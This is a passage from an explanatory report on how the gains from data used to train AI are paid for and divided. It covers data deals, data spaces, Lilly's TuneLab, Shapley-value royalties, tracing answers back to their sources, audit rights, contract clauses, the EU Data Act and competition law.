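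*A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2022) covers 97 companies that trade data. It found 2,015 sellers with more than 210,000 products on public marketplaces, where marketing and financial data were the most common. It also found that most information never reached a marketplace, and that companies sharing data often negotiated privately. One unsolved problem it lists is how to pay sellers in proportion to their contribution to an AI model.

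### What AI developers pay

The largest sales of data for AI are private deals of this kind. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected public reports of them and distinguish several ways of paying:

| What the buyer pays for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Single items | Books at $5,000 per title, music at €0.30 to €2 per track, video at $1 to $4 per minute |
| Access to a collection for a set time | OpenAI pays News Corp more than $250 million over five years; Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year |
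| Work on existing data, such as labelling | The services of Scale AI |
| New data made to order | Training data written by experts whom the company Mercor recruits |

Some sellers take part of the payment in services. News Corp, for example, also receives credits for using OpenAI's models, which makes it harder for the company to switch to another supplier later. Free public collections limit what sellers can charge, because buyers can use them instead.

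Companies have also begun to sell their internal records. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), the platform Asset Hub has handled more than 150 deals in which failed start-ups sold code or workplace messages. In August 2026, Google paid $10 million for the bankrupt Spirit Airlines' data, including 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, or less than 2 cents per email or chat message. A manager at Surge AI, which buys such data, said that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. But no company has published a test of how much real workplace data improve a model compared with the alternatives, so it is hard to tell whether Google overpaid or underpaid.

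### A survey of 73 deals

Jia and colleagues examined 73 publicly known data deals from 2016 to 2025, mostly between AI developers and publishers, image libraries or online platforms. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. The parties disclosed no amount in 57 deals, and the known amounts total about $677 million. Only six deals mention any share of revenue for the people who created the data. The amount is public for just one of the six, at $2,500 per book from the publisher HarperCollins.

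Jia and colleagues' count of six is probably too low. They list the French newspaper Le Monde's deal with OpenAI without a revenue share, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its AI income. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found payments to the original creators in 7 of 24 major deals. Both counts cover only deals that became public, and Jia and colleagues note that theirs leans towards large, English-language and American ones.

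Most news publishers accepted a fixed sum, and the public terms don't link it to later use of the data or to the developer's revenue. A fixed sum gives the seller certain income, and nobody has to measure what the data contributed. But if the model succeeds, the developer keeps the gain. Jia and colleagues also argue that a seller who has already been paid has no reason to keep the data accurate or the consent records in order.

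They propose three changes:

- **Testing before buying.** A developer would train small models on samples of the available data sets and estimate from the results how much each set, or each combination, would improve the full model. Sellers whose data work well together could then bargain as a group.
- **Records of origin.** Every data set and model would carry a record of whose data went into it. An audit of more than 1,800 data sets, which they cite, found that over 70% lacked licence information.
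- **Prices that follow usefulness.** Developers could bid for a group of data sets using the test results, or pay the group a share of later revenue. The sellers would divide the money by a rule such as the Shapley value.

The first change would let buyers judge a dataset without receiving all of it and give sellers some idea of its worth before they negotiate. It works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones, which researchers have shown for some kinds of data and models but not for many others. Sellers could also tailor their data to the test. Where many sellers have similar data, a buyer can still choose the cheapest, so better measurement may only confirm that each seller's contribution is small.

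Jia and colleagues have not built or tested the system. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that estimates of what data contribute to a company's output would ideally be based on its training data, model performance and revenue, but that no public source has all three.

### Data spaces: barter and donation

Some companies exchange data without putting a price on them. A data space is a network in which companies exchange data directly under common technical and legal rules. Each company keeps its data on its own systems and sets conditions for their use, while the network's technical operator sees only descriptions of the data. *To sell, to donate, or to barter?* (Ammann and Hess, 2025) compares two data spaces that German ministries helped to fund, using interviews with 26 experts, ten on each and six who knew both.

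| | Catena-X | Mobility Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Carmakers, their suppliers and software companies | Transport companies, start-ups and public agencies |
| Terms | Data for data | Sale or donation |
| Starting point | Agreed uses, with software for each | A catalogue of available data |
| Main difficulty in earning from data | Power of the largest companies | Setting prices |

In Catena-X, companies in the car industry's supply chain barter data for particular purposes. For example, a supplier learns how many parts its customers will need and tells its own suppliers what it will need from them, so that they can all plan production. They also exchange data on carbon footprints and the origin of parts, partly because the law requires it. The benefits are mostly lower costs and a better reputation with customers, and several participants found them hard to express in money.

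Companies that barter data don't have to set a price, but the exchange still determines how the gains are divided. When the two pump-servicing companies combined their records, the small one saved far more than the large one because it needed the other's data more. In Catena-X, bargaining power seems to favor the large companies instead. Carmakers can require suppliers to join to win a contract, and some suppliers hand over data without receiving any. One consultant knew of no small or medium-sized company that had joined because the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. Fink and colleagues had expected companies of this size to gain the most from other companies' data. Smaller members can propose new uses through the association that governs Catena-X, though some participants thought the existing uses mainly served the large companies.

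The Mobility Data Space is closer to a marketplace. Providers list data on traffic, weather or parking in a catalogue and can set a price, but they rarely do. Some data are free because the law obliges public agencies to publish them. Some companies give data away so that their services appear in other companies' apps. Participants who wanted to charge didn't know how much to ask, and buyers often didn't know what to do with the data.

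In both data spaces, each company keeps whatever it makes from the data it receives, so there is no joint revenue to divide. The organisations that govern the data spaces don't aim to make a profit, unlike the owner of a typical online platform. But this independence has a drawback for the participants, since a network without a central data store is more complicated to run. The interviews show how participants saw these benefits and drawbacks, but don't measure their size.

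Many data spaces never get as far as these two. *Business data sharing has a funding problem beyond the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, about who will keep paying for a project once it is built. In February 2026, only 25 of the 235 initiatives in an industry registry, most of them European, were in operation. The Mobility Data Space was free to use while public money covered its costs. Since January 2025 it has charged members a fee based on their annual revenue, even if they donate their data.

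## Selling the shared model as a service

If an orchestrator trains a shared model, runs it on its own computers and charges outsiders to use it, the contributors have a joint income to divide, unlike the members of a data space. A waterworks might send in a pump's readings and receive a forecast of when the pump will fail, paying by subscription or per forecast. *AI Exchange Platforms* (Schneider and Abraham, 2025) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell the use of AI models through their cloud businesses. It compares 26 platforms from the viewpoint of model suppliers and users. The companies whose data went into a model are a third group, and they share in the revenue only if the orchestrator has agreed to it.

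Hosting the model lets the orchestrator count every use and cut off customers who don't pay, whereas a customer with its own copy could use it without limit or pass it on. But hosting doesn't remove every risk. Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to such deals, notes that customers with direct access might extract training data from the model or train a competing model on its answers.

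### Where one euro goes

Suppose the pump makers sell forecasts through an orchestrator, and a waterworks pays one euro. The contract might divide the money like this:

| | Cents |
|---|---|
| Computing | 20 |
| Orchestrator's fee (a quarter of the remaining 80 cents) | 20 |
| Company A | 32.5 |
| Company B | 20 |
| Company C | 7.5 |

The last three amounts make up the contributor pool of 60 cents, which the companies divide in proportion to their Shapley values of 6.5, 4 and 1.5. On revenue of 12 million euros a year, A receives 3.9 million, B 2.4 million and C 900,000.

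Two contracts that both pay the contributors 60 cents per euro of revenue today can pay very different amounts if computing costs change. If those costs rise to 50 cents per euro of revenue, a contract for 60% of revenue still pays 60 cents, and the orchestrator loses 10 cents on every euro. A contract for three quarters of the revenue left after computing costs pays 37.5 cents, and the orchestrator keeps 12.5.

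The orchestrator may also want to recover its training costs before it pays anyone. If it spent 3 million euros on training and may keep the pool until it has recovered that sum, the contributors get nothing from the first 5 million euros of revenue. For the pump makers, that would be the first five months.

### Four ways to pay contributors

The orchestrator can let contributors use the model for free in exchange for their data. Nobody has to score the data, and neither side pays the other. The orchestrator pays for the computing and bears the risk that the data are useless. Each contributor risks giving its data to a model that doesn't help it. A contributor can't easily undo this because, as Goodwin explains, a model may go on reflecting a company's data even after the developer has deleted the original files.

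A fixed licence fee, which most news publishers in Jia and colleagues' survey accepted, puts the sales risk on the orchestrator. A pool that receives a percentage of revenue puts most of it on the contributors. Suppose the orchestrator either pays the pump makers 5 million euros a year in fixed fees or gives them 60% of revenue, and computing takes 20% of revenue. The amounts are in millions of euros:

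| Yearly revenue | Fixed fees: contributors | Fixed fees: orchestrator | Pool: contributors | Pool: orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The partners can divide a pool of money from sales according to the scores they measured for each company's data during or after training. Each company then knows its percentage for as long as the model is on sale, but not how much money it will receive. It also bears the risk that the test set undervalues its data.

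Under a per-use royalty, the orchestrator scores each company's contribution to every answer it sells. The customers' questions replace the test set, so the companies don't have to agree on one. If most questions are about cold pumps, the company whose data help most with cold pumps earns the most. But a company whose data cover rare failures may earn nothing for years, even though customers subscribe partly because the model would recognise such a failure.

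Because the Shapley value is additive, the payments a company receives for individual answers over a year add up to what it would receive if the partners divided the whole year's revenue at once.

### Lilly TuneLab

The drugmaker Eli Lilly runs the best-known scheme that gives companies free access to models in return for data. The platform, TuneLab, opened in September 2025. According to Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access* (2025), the data behind the first models cost more than a billion dollars to obtain. The data come from experiments on hundreds of thousands of molecules and cover safety, how the body handles a drug, and other tests done before human trials. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* reports that TuneLab started with 18 models, some for predicting the properties of small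 molecules and others for assessing antibodies.

A third party hosts the platform, so Lilly and its partners don't hand each other any data. Buntz (2025) reports in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* that the software comes from Rhino Federated Computing and uses NVIDIA FLARE, the system on which Roth and colleagues simulated their five banks. The partners use federated learning to train Lilly's models further on their own test results, and Lilly distributes the improved version.

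Lilly chooses the partners. BioPharma Dive reports that to join, a start-up must have a small molecule or an antibody in preclinical development, the stage before human trials. This excludes companies that have an idea but no laboratory results to contribute. About a dozen start-ups had joined at launch, including Circle Pharma, Firefly Bio and insitro. Insitro also agreed to build new models for the platform, in addition to contributing data.

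By June 2026 Lilly was working with about 100 smaller biotech companies, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Dave Ricks, Lilly's chief executive, compared the arrangement to an app store for scientists, a phrase also used in the headline of The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026). The number of companies may grow quickly, because Lilly now offers the models through software that laboratories already use. Benchling (2026) announced that its more than 1,300 biotech customers would be able to opt in during the year. Revvity Signals, another software company, pays part of the programme's costs and gives participants free credits for running the models, according to its *TuneLab at Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026).

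The partners pay no money and, according to Drug Discovery News, Lilly makes no demands on their intellectual property. A TuneLab partner can therefore develop the drug candidates that come out of the model without owing Lilly a share. Goodwin argues that the most valuable rights in such collaborations usually concern these candidates.

The main criticism is that Lilly gains most. Drug Discovery News points out that every partner helps train Lilly's models, and that wide use could make them the standard way to judge early drug candidates. This would give Lilly influence over other companies' research and tie small companies more closely to it. Ricks has confirmed that Lilly's own scientists also use the models.

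The learning curve supports part of this criticism. Like the large company in the pump-servicing example, Lilly may gain more in total than a small partner, because it has far more molecules to test with the models than a start-up with one candidate. Its partners also work on kinds of molecules that Lilly may never have studied, and data on new kinds of molecules helped most in Merck KGaA's experiment.

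A start-up could not have afforded to produce Eli Lilly's data, so each partner probably gains more than Lilly in proportion to its size. Lilly also took on the cost and the risk. It gives no figure for how much partners' updates have improved the models, and its estimate that over 90% of participants will benefit was a forecast. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether Lilly gains more than all its partners together.

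Lilly could begin to charge for TuneLab's models or ask for more data, and a start-up that has organised its testing around the models would find it hard to refuse. Some TuneLab companies can try Chai Discovery's protein-design models for free, but they already need a licence from Chai to carry a design into further preclinical work.

It is also unclear how many companies will contribute their best data. BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than Big Tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that better technology has reduced the risk of exposing data, but companies may still hesitate because other participants benefit from the resulting models. In Benchling's survey, fewer than a quarter of young biotech companies keen on AI took part in any data-sharing consortium.

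### Tracing an answer to data

Photo agencies have paid royalties for decades. *Should ChatGPT and Bard Share Revenue with Their Data Providers?* (Zhang, 2023) reports that Getty Images pays contributors 20% of the price of a picture and 25% of the price of a video, while iStock pays its exclusive contributors between 15% and 45%. The agency knows whom to pay because the customer chose a particular picture. A model's answer, however, may draw on thousands of records from several companies, with no list of which ones were used.

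Tracing an answer to its sources is easiest when the service looks up documents before it answers, as AI search engines do, because the operator can record which documents the service retrieved. The operator still has to decide how much each document mattered, and in a study by Mobius and colleagues, newsrooms' earnings changed with the rule used to decide this.

Zhang proposes scoring every data provider on each question by sorting the answer into subject areas or by measuring how closely its text resembles the provider's. The method should depend very little on the AI system, so that an outsider could run it, and be simple enough to explain to the providers. However, similar text doesn't show that a provider's data was used. If two pump makers hold similar repair logs and only one maker's logs went into the model, the scores would credit both.

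A more direct method is to ask how much less likely the answer would have been without a company's data. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) do this in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. They define the value of a coalition S for an answer *x* as

*v*(S) = log *p*_S(*x*),

where *p*_S(*x*) is the probability that a model trained on the coalition's data gives that answer. Each contributor's Shapley value, divided by the total for all contributors, is its share of the royalty.

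Suppose a waterworks asks why a pump is vibrating, and the model answers that a bearing is worn. A model trained only on public data would give this answer with a probability of 10%. Adding A's data alone raises the probability to 40%, adding B's alone raises it to 20%, and adding both raises it to 40%. Measured by the base-2 logarithm of the probability, A adds 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. B adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins after A, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Out of a royalty of 6 cents, A gets 4.5 cents and B gets 1.5.

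In the paper's experiments with generated artwork, the method picked out the most relevant sources. It would be expensive for a pump service with ten contributors, because the orchestrator would have to train a model for each of the 1,023 coalitions and run every answer through all of them. Scoring only a random sample of answers could cut the running costs, but not the training costs.

The formula also pays for data that makes an answer more likely, even if the answer is wrong. If the bearing was fine and A's misleading records caused the mistake, A would still receive the larger royalty. The pump makers could correct this by paying only for forecasts that prove accurate, but payment would then have to wait until someone has opened the pump.

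For large language models, researchers estimate influence from gradients, much as Wang, Mittal and colleagues do when they score records during training. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied such a method to a model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 160 billion tokens of its training text. Their method was the best at finding passages that had influenced the model's answers, but a much older technique, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, was better at finding passages that stated the fact asked about.

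A royalty contract therefore has to specify whether it pays for stating a fact or for influencing the model's answer. A publisher that reported a fact first will want payment for stating it, but some of the most influential passages did not contain the fact and only made the model familiar with the names or the type of question. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models, so the conflict may shrink as models grow. The study tested whether the method finds influential passages, which is easier than working out what percentage of an answer each company should be paid for.

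### A model with removable parts

Tracing becomes simpler if each company's data affect only one part of the model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues describe such a language model, built in 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains an additional module on its own computers. The owners then contribute their modules instead of their data, and the combined model needs no further joint training. It chooses which modules to use as it writes.

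Anyone running the model can switch a module on or off without retraining. Shi and colleagues tested versions with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks, using seven specialised data sets as stand-ins for private ones.

This design would greatly reduce the computation needed for the Shapley royalty. The orchestrator can find out what the model would answer without B's data by switching off B's module. Ten companies would need to train ten modules instead of 1,023 models, although scoring one answer exactly would still mean running the model under 1,024 combinations of modules. Since no module is trained on another owner's data, the model with only A's and B's modules is also close to what A and B could offer without C. The partners could use such partial models to check whether a division lies in the core, which they can't do with scores from a single joint training run.

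Modules also change what happens when a contributor leaves. In an ordinary shared model, a departing company's data have already shaped all the parameters, so the orchestrator can keep selling the model. With FlexOlmo's design, a company can demand that the orchestrator switch off its module when the contract ends. Because customers may notice the difference, the company keeps some bargaining power, provided it can verify that the orchestrator has complied.

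FlexOlmo is a research model without a payment scheme. Training a separate module on each company's data may also suit some industries better than others. A module for legal documents is useful by itself, but pump makers gain from combining their records, which reveals patterns that no single company could see. Separate modules might miss some of these patterns.

### What publishers receive

AI search companies have started to pay publishers from shared pools of money. In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, and promised publishers 80% of the revenue. It pays them when readers visit their sites, when its search answers cite them, and when AI agents use their sites to carry out tasks. Perplexity set aside an initial $42.5 million for these payments.

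At 4 dollars per subscriber per month, Perplexity would need about 885,000 subscribers for a full year to fill a pool of that size. The initial sum therefore works more like a guarantee than a share of proceeds, and it moves the early risk from the publishers to Perplexity. The high percentage applies only to income from this subscription, not to Perplexity's whole income.

ProRata, a start-up that runs the AI search engine Gist, gives publishers half of its revenue. It estimates how much each article contributed to an answer and pays in proportion. It announced no guaranteed total, so the publishers' income depends on whether Gist attracts users.

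| | Perplexity's Comet Plus | ProRata's Gist |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' share | 80% of subscription revenue | 50% of revenue |
| Basis of payment | Visits, citations and agents' actions | Estimated contribution to each answer |
| Amount announced | $42.5 million at the start | None |

Perplexity's measure is easier to check, because a publisher can compare some of the reported visits with its own website records. ProRata's comes closer to paying for what an article added to an answer, but publishers have to trust the company's calculation. Both schemes pay for articles that the system uses when it answers, so they don't help a pump maker whose records were used to train the model.

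### The orchestrator's bargaining power

The pump makers' orchestrator takes a fee of 2.4 million euros a year. Whether it can keep that fee depends on what the three companies would lose without it. If they could find customers and run the service themselves for 1 million a year on top of the computing costs, they would gain 1.4 million by replacing the orchestrator. If doing so would cost them 4 million, the orchestrator could safely ask for a higher fee.

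The orchestrator's bargaining position improves once the model is on sale, because it then has the trained model, the customers' contracts and the records of what customers ask. Contributors who leave would have to pay for training again and win the customers back. Contributors will therefore get better terms if they settle the fee before training and keep a copy of the model with an independent host.

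A contributor's bargaining power also depends on how many other contributors there are. If C withdrew its data before the next training run, the pump service would lose 3 million of its 12 million in revenue, so the orchestrator has to listen to C. One TuneLab partner among 100 has little leverage over Lilly unless many partners act together. Contributors can also own the orchestrator jointly, as banks own Swift. An orchestrator with no outside owners has less reason to overcharge its members, though the largest members may still dominate it.

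### Who could check the accounts

The orchestrator knows how much the model earns, but contributors see only what the orchestrator reports. They would need to check the revenue, the costs and the scores used to divide the pool.

Bundling is the easiest way to understate revenue without lying. Suppose the orchestrator sells a maintenance package for 100 euros and assigns 20 euros of the price to the forecasts. The contributors' 60% share is then 12 euros, even though customers may be buying the package mainly for the forecasts. Perplexity includes Comet Plus in its more expensive plans, so it has to decide how much of each plan's price to assign to the service. A pool based on revenue would also pay nothing for internal use, such as when Lilly's scientists use a model that partners helped to improve, because nobody makes a sale.

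Goodwin lists audit rights among the terms that can control how a model owner uses another company's data. Contributors could ask for similar rights to audit the accounts, and an independent accountant could compare reported sales with invoices and cloud-computing bills. A third-party host such as the one TuneLab uses would be well placed to count uses of the model, but may be reluctant to contradict the orchestrator if the orchestrator pays it.

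Contributors can test the count by buying forecasts under other names and asking the auditor whether all of these purchases appear in the records. If the orchestrator leaves out 10% of sales at random, the chance that 50 test purchases all appear is about 0.5%. If it leaves out 2%, the chance is 36%, so catching small omissions takes several hundred purchases.

The scores are the hardest part to audit. An accountant can't tell whether A deserved 4.5 cents for an answer, and a technical auditor would need the model, the contributors' modules or data, and the customers' questions. Customers may not want to share those questions. A waterworks, for example, may not want outsiders to see where its pumps are failing. The auditor could recalculate the scores for a random sample of answers from consenting customers, but the orchestrator must not know beforehand which answers the auditor will choose.

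## Contracts and law

Contributors can inspect an orchestrator's accounts only if their contract allows it. The contract also settles who owns the model, who may sell it and what happens when a company leaves. Companies rely on these terms far more than on the payment formulas researchers have proposed.

### What networks do now

The best evidence on current practice comes from *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025). Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. Ten worked for platforms that supply the software and support, seven were researchers and four worked for organisations that own data. About half were involved in systems already in use.

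All the interviewees described projects run under contracts that set out how training works, what data each member must bring, who may use the model, and the penalties for breaking the agreement. A contract can't stop a member from submitting false data, but it lets the others take that member to court. In every deployment a single trusted party coordinated the training, usually the member that led the consortium. One interviewee in finance said that outside partners refused to talk to one another and would deal only with the coordinator.

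Networks divide the gains by giving every member the final model, and each member contributes roughly the same amount of data. Kuo and colleagues found only one real project with contribution scores, and academic researchers calculated those scores on a system separate from the members' own network.

The rule addresses a common complaint, that members with the least data gain the most from a shared model. If all members are about the same size, they have little reason to complain, and companies with equivalent data would get equal shares under the Shapley value anyway.

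The equal quota works badly for companies of different sizes. The two pump-servicing companies had 1,600 and 100 breakdown records. If each contributes only 100, the small company can train on 200 records instead of 1,700, and its saving drops from about 30 euros per pump to 12. The large company receives the same 100 records and saves 30 cents either way, so the quota gives it no further reason to join.

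If the two companies combined all their records, the small one would save about 30,300 euros a year and the large one about 4,800. The large company would still lose money by joining if lawyers and data preparation cost it 10,000 euros a year. But if the small company paid it 10,000 euros a year, the large one would gain about 4,800 euros a year and the small one about 20,300.

But the companies would have to agree on those savings first, whereas anyone can count records. Formal schemes also need a test set, a measure and protection against cheating, which take time and money that a small network may not have. One platform employee told Kuo and colleagues that data probably has to be valued case by case, and that members should start by asking what they all stand to gain.

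The interviews don't show that contribution scores are useless, because the companies that need them most may never have joined a network. The amount of data is also an unreliable guide to its value, as airline D's engine records showed. Still, equal contributions are a sensible starting point for a few similar companies, and scoring becomes worthwhile when a partner with unusual data, or much more of it, would otherwise stay away.

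Sweeney, Barker and Shank point out in *Trustworthy AI Data Communities (AI-DCs)* that the cost of joining a consortium can exclude small organisations. They also describe a rule that falls between equal quotas and scoring. In the Higher Education Data Sharing Consortium, almost 200 institutions choose whether to share data, and only those that do get the resulting reports.

*Cortex-FL* (2026) proposes a more formal system, in which software agents help companies find partners and draw up participation agreements. It keeps verifiable records of training rewards and payments. Each company approves payments itself or sets a policy with limits on the amount and deadline. These records could prove that a member received what the others promised, but not that the promise was fair.

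### Three kinds of deal

In July 2026 Goodwin described three structures for AI research deals in the life sciences:

| Structure | How it works | What the contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner runs the analysis | The customer gets results and never touches the model, but may supply data | Whether the owner may keep the data, train on them and use what it learns for other customers |
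| The model owner licenses the model | The customer runs the model on its own data | Whether the customer may train a competing model on the answers, and who keeps a version adapted to its data |
| A consortium trains a shared model | Members supply data and get access to the model | Who owns the improvements, and what rights members have in the model and its results |

When the model's owner runs the analysis, the right to train on the customer's data can be part of the price. Suppose an analysis costs 10 million euros, or 8 million if the owner may train on the data. A customer that takes the discount has sold that right for 2 million, however much the owner later earns from the improved model.

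A licence also exposes the customer to the risk that the owner trained the model on data it had no right to use. That could compromise the customer's later work, including its applications for drug approval. The contract therefore needs a warranty about the origin of the data and a rule on who pays if the warranty is false.

Goodwin's lawyers, who use TuneLab as their example of a consortium, see no established answers yet to the ownership questions in such deals. They earn money advising on these contracts, but Kuo and colleagues also found that each network negotiates its terms from scratch.

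### Clauses that divide the gains

**Ownership.** Companies in the EU can sign a research and development agreement before training starts. According to *The governance of federated learning* (Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci, 2025), the agreement covers who owns the rights and has access to the results, how the parties register and license those rights, and what happens to them when the agreement ends.

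Joint ownership alone doesn't settle who may sell the model. Suppose each pump maker may license it freely, and C, which receives an eighth of the joint revenue, persuades waterworks that pay the group 1 million euros a year to buy from C instead. C then collects the whole million and loses only the 125,000 euros it received from those sales before.

A field-of-use clause limits what each partner may do with the model. For example, A, B and C could all use it on their own machines, while only the orchestrator sells forecasts. Such a clause can also replace part of a partner's payment. A might accept a smaller share of the revenue in return for the sole right to sell forecasts to chemical plants.

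**Improvements.** If B adapts the model to very hot pumps, the contract should settle whether the others get the adapted version. If they get it for free, B has less reason to do the work, but if they get nothing, B profits from a product built partly on their data. The partners could let B keep the new version and license it to the others at a price agreed in advance.

**Costs.** Kuo and colleagues list infrastructure costs among the issues on which negotiations most often fail. Suppose running the project costs the pump makers 1.2 million euros a year. If they split this equally, C pays 400,000 euros and keeps 1.1 million of its 1.5 million. If they pay in proportion to their Shapley values, C pays 150,000 and keeps 1.35 million. The choice matters much less to A, which keeps 6.1 million under the equal split and 5.85 million under the proportional one.

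Contributors can use audit rights to check revenue, and also whether the orchestrator has kept to the agreed limits on data use and deleted files on time. The data checks are most useful before training, because deleting a file doesn't undo what the model learned from it.

**Late entry.** Each new member usually adds less accuracy than the one before, so Barbereau and colleagues expect early contributors to argue that latecomers deserve less. Early members have also already paid to set up the network. A buy-in fee can share that cost separately from the value of the data. If A, B and C each spent 1 million euros on the first training run, a fourth company could pay each of them 250,000 euros, so that all four have spent 750,000. The partners would then recalculate their shares of future revenue.

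**Exit.** Several researchers told Kuo and colleagues that members need a way to withdraw from a model. Withdrawal is possible if the coordinator combines the companies' models only once. In the earlier example, the second company contributed ¼ × 4.0 = 1.0 to the combined value of 2.5. If it leaves, the coordinator subtracts 1.0 and divides the remaining 1.5 by ¾, which restores the first company's value of 2.0. This no longer works after several rounds, because the first company has continued training from the combined values. FlexOlmo's removable modules avoid this problem.

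Where nobody can remove the data from the model, the contract can require payment for its continued use. For instance, if B left, it could receive its full share of revenue for one year and half that share the next. If revenue stayed at 12 million euros, B would receive 4 million and then 2 million. The payments could then end, because breakdown records lose value as pump designs change. The contract should also state whether B keeps a copy of the model and whether it gets later updates.

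### Who runs the network

Barbereau and colleagues developed a guide to choosing an orchestrator from discussions with 15 experts in health, finance and energy. Companies consider whether they compete or cooperate over data, then whether to use a central server, and finally who should own the model. The answers point towards one of several forms of organisation:

- In a consortium, independent organisations share ownership and usually don't sell the model.
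- In a joint venture, they set up a new company, which typically does sell it.
- A neutral third party can run the training without a stake in the result. For a fraud model shared by banks, this might be a financial regulator.
- A single company can keep everything in-house, as Google does with the model behind its phone keyboard.

The guide was tested on only four mature applications. Three are medical consortia, including a tumour project with data from 71 sites on six continents, and the fourth is Google's keyboard. None involves competitors dividing revenue, so the case for a joint venture among companies like the pump makers rests on reasoning alone.

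Whoever starts a network tends to control it, and may design it so that the others can't easily leave. Kuo and colleagues heard that in larger networks, an "inner circle" of members that are the most experienced or have invested the most makes the decisions. The others are content to follow because they benefit anyway, but that may change when the decision is about a new test set or a higher fee.

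Voting rules can protect both the largest contributor and its smaller partners. If the pump makers vote in proportion to their Shapley values, A has 54% of the votes, B 33% and C 13%, so A decides everything under a simple majority. If each company has one vote, B and C can overrule A, which brings most of the value. With proportional votes and a 60% threshold, A needs one partner's support, and B and C can't decide anything without A.

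### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, comes closest to regulating what one company pays another for data. It covers data from connected products, such as cars or pumps with sensors. A waterworks can require the maker of its pump to pass the readings to another company, such as a repair firm. The maker needs a contract with the waterworks to use any readings that aren't personal data. Pump makers therefore need their customers' agreement before training a shared model on these readings, and a large customer could ask for a discount in return.

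Article 9 lets the maker charge the receiving company "reasonable" compensation. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026) explain how to calculate it:

- The maker can charge the necessary costs of supplying the data, such as transmitting them and checking who is asking.
- It may add a margin that reflects its investment in collecting the data. The margin should be lower if others helped to generate the data, and the maker can't charge again for sensors that the product's price has already covered.
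- Small and medium-sized companies and non-profit research organisations pay only the direct costs of their own request, without a margin. Companies linked to a larger group don't get this protection.
- The maker may ask whether the recipient will compete with it, but not how much profit the recipient expects.

Suppose it costs A 500 euros to send a waterworks' readings to C, which expects to earn 100,000 euros from them. If C is a small company, A can charge at most 500 euros. If C is large, A can add a margin for its investment, but it can't base the price on what C expects to earn. The Shapley value would split the gain between them, but under Article 9 C would keep most of it.

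The difference is justified because the waterworks ran the pump that produced the readings and only A can supply them, so a price based on their value could put repair firms out of business. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a voluntary pool, because its members can refuse to take part.

Compensation has been one of the most contentious parts of the EU Data Act, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU Data Act in practice* (2026). The consultation on the draft guidelines for calculating it closed on 20 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on calculation of reasonable compensation*), and no final version appears to have followed.

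The Data Act may also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package to amend it and several other laws (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). EU governments agreed their position in October 2026. The European Parliament should settle its own in February, and only then can the final negotiations begin (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The existing rules on compensation apply until the two sides agree.

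Companies that share data voluntarily can set their own price. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, published in October 2026, includes a model contract that they can use, change or ignore. An unfair term that one company imposes on another isn't binding. A supplier whose customer pushes it into a data space such as Catena-X could therefore challenge a one-sided liability clause, but not a low payment, because the test for unfair terms doesn't cover whether the price is adequate.

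### Competition law

Companies that compete must also avoid breaking competition law when they calculate payments. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can count as such an agreement. Federated learning keeps each company's raw data separate, but the side payment between the two taxi companies depended on both companies' costs and on how easily customers switch, so calculating it may require them to share sensitive information.

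When rivals have to explain the price of data under the Data Act, the Commission's draft suggests that they share no more than necessary and use a "clean team", a small group of employees who are bound to secrecy and have no part in the recipient's commercial work. The taxi companies could go further and give their figures to an outside accountant, who would tell them only the payment amount.

A 2023 EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements from the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. For competitors, the exemption generally requires a combined market share of no more than 25%. Every partner must also have full access to the final results, and partners may not charge one another so much for access that they effectively prevent it. If training a shared model counts as joint research, giving small contributors a deliberately weakened model could lose the group the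 exemption. Giving everyone the full model and settling the difference in money would fit the rule better. An agreement outside the exemption can still be legal, but the companies have to justify it themselves.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. Ventures that notify the authorities are also liable for only the actual damages, instead of three times that amount, if they lose a lawsuit. This protection doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or profits that the venture doesn't reasonably need. In December 2024 the two federal competition authorities withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaborations between competitors, leaving companies to rely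 on the statutes and court decisions.

Neither legal system prescribes how to divide the gains, but both make it risky for rivals to pool revenue, which Huang and colleagues proposed. Selling forecasts through a joint venture is easier to defend if the partners could not have offered the service separately. The pump makers would have some trouble arguing this, since A and B could each sell forecasts alone.

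### China's policy on data revenue

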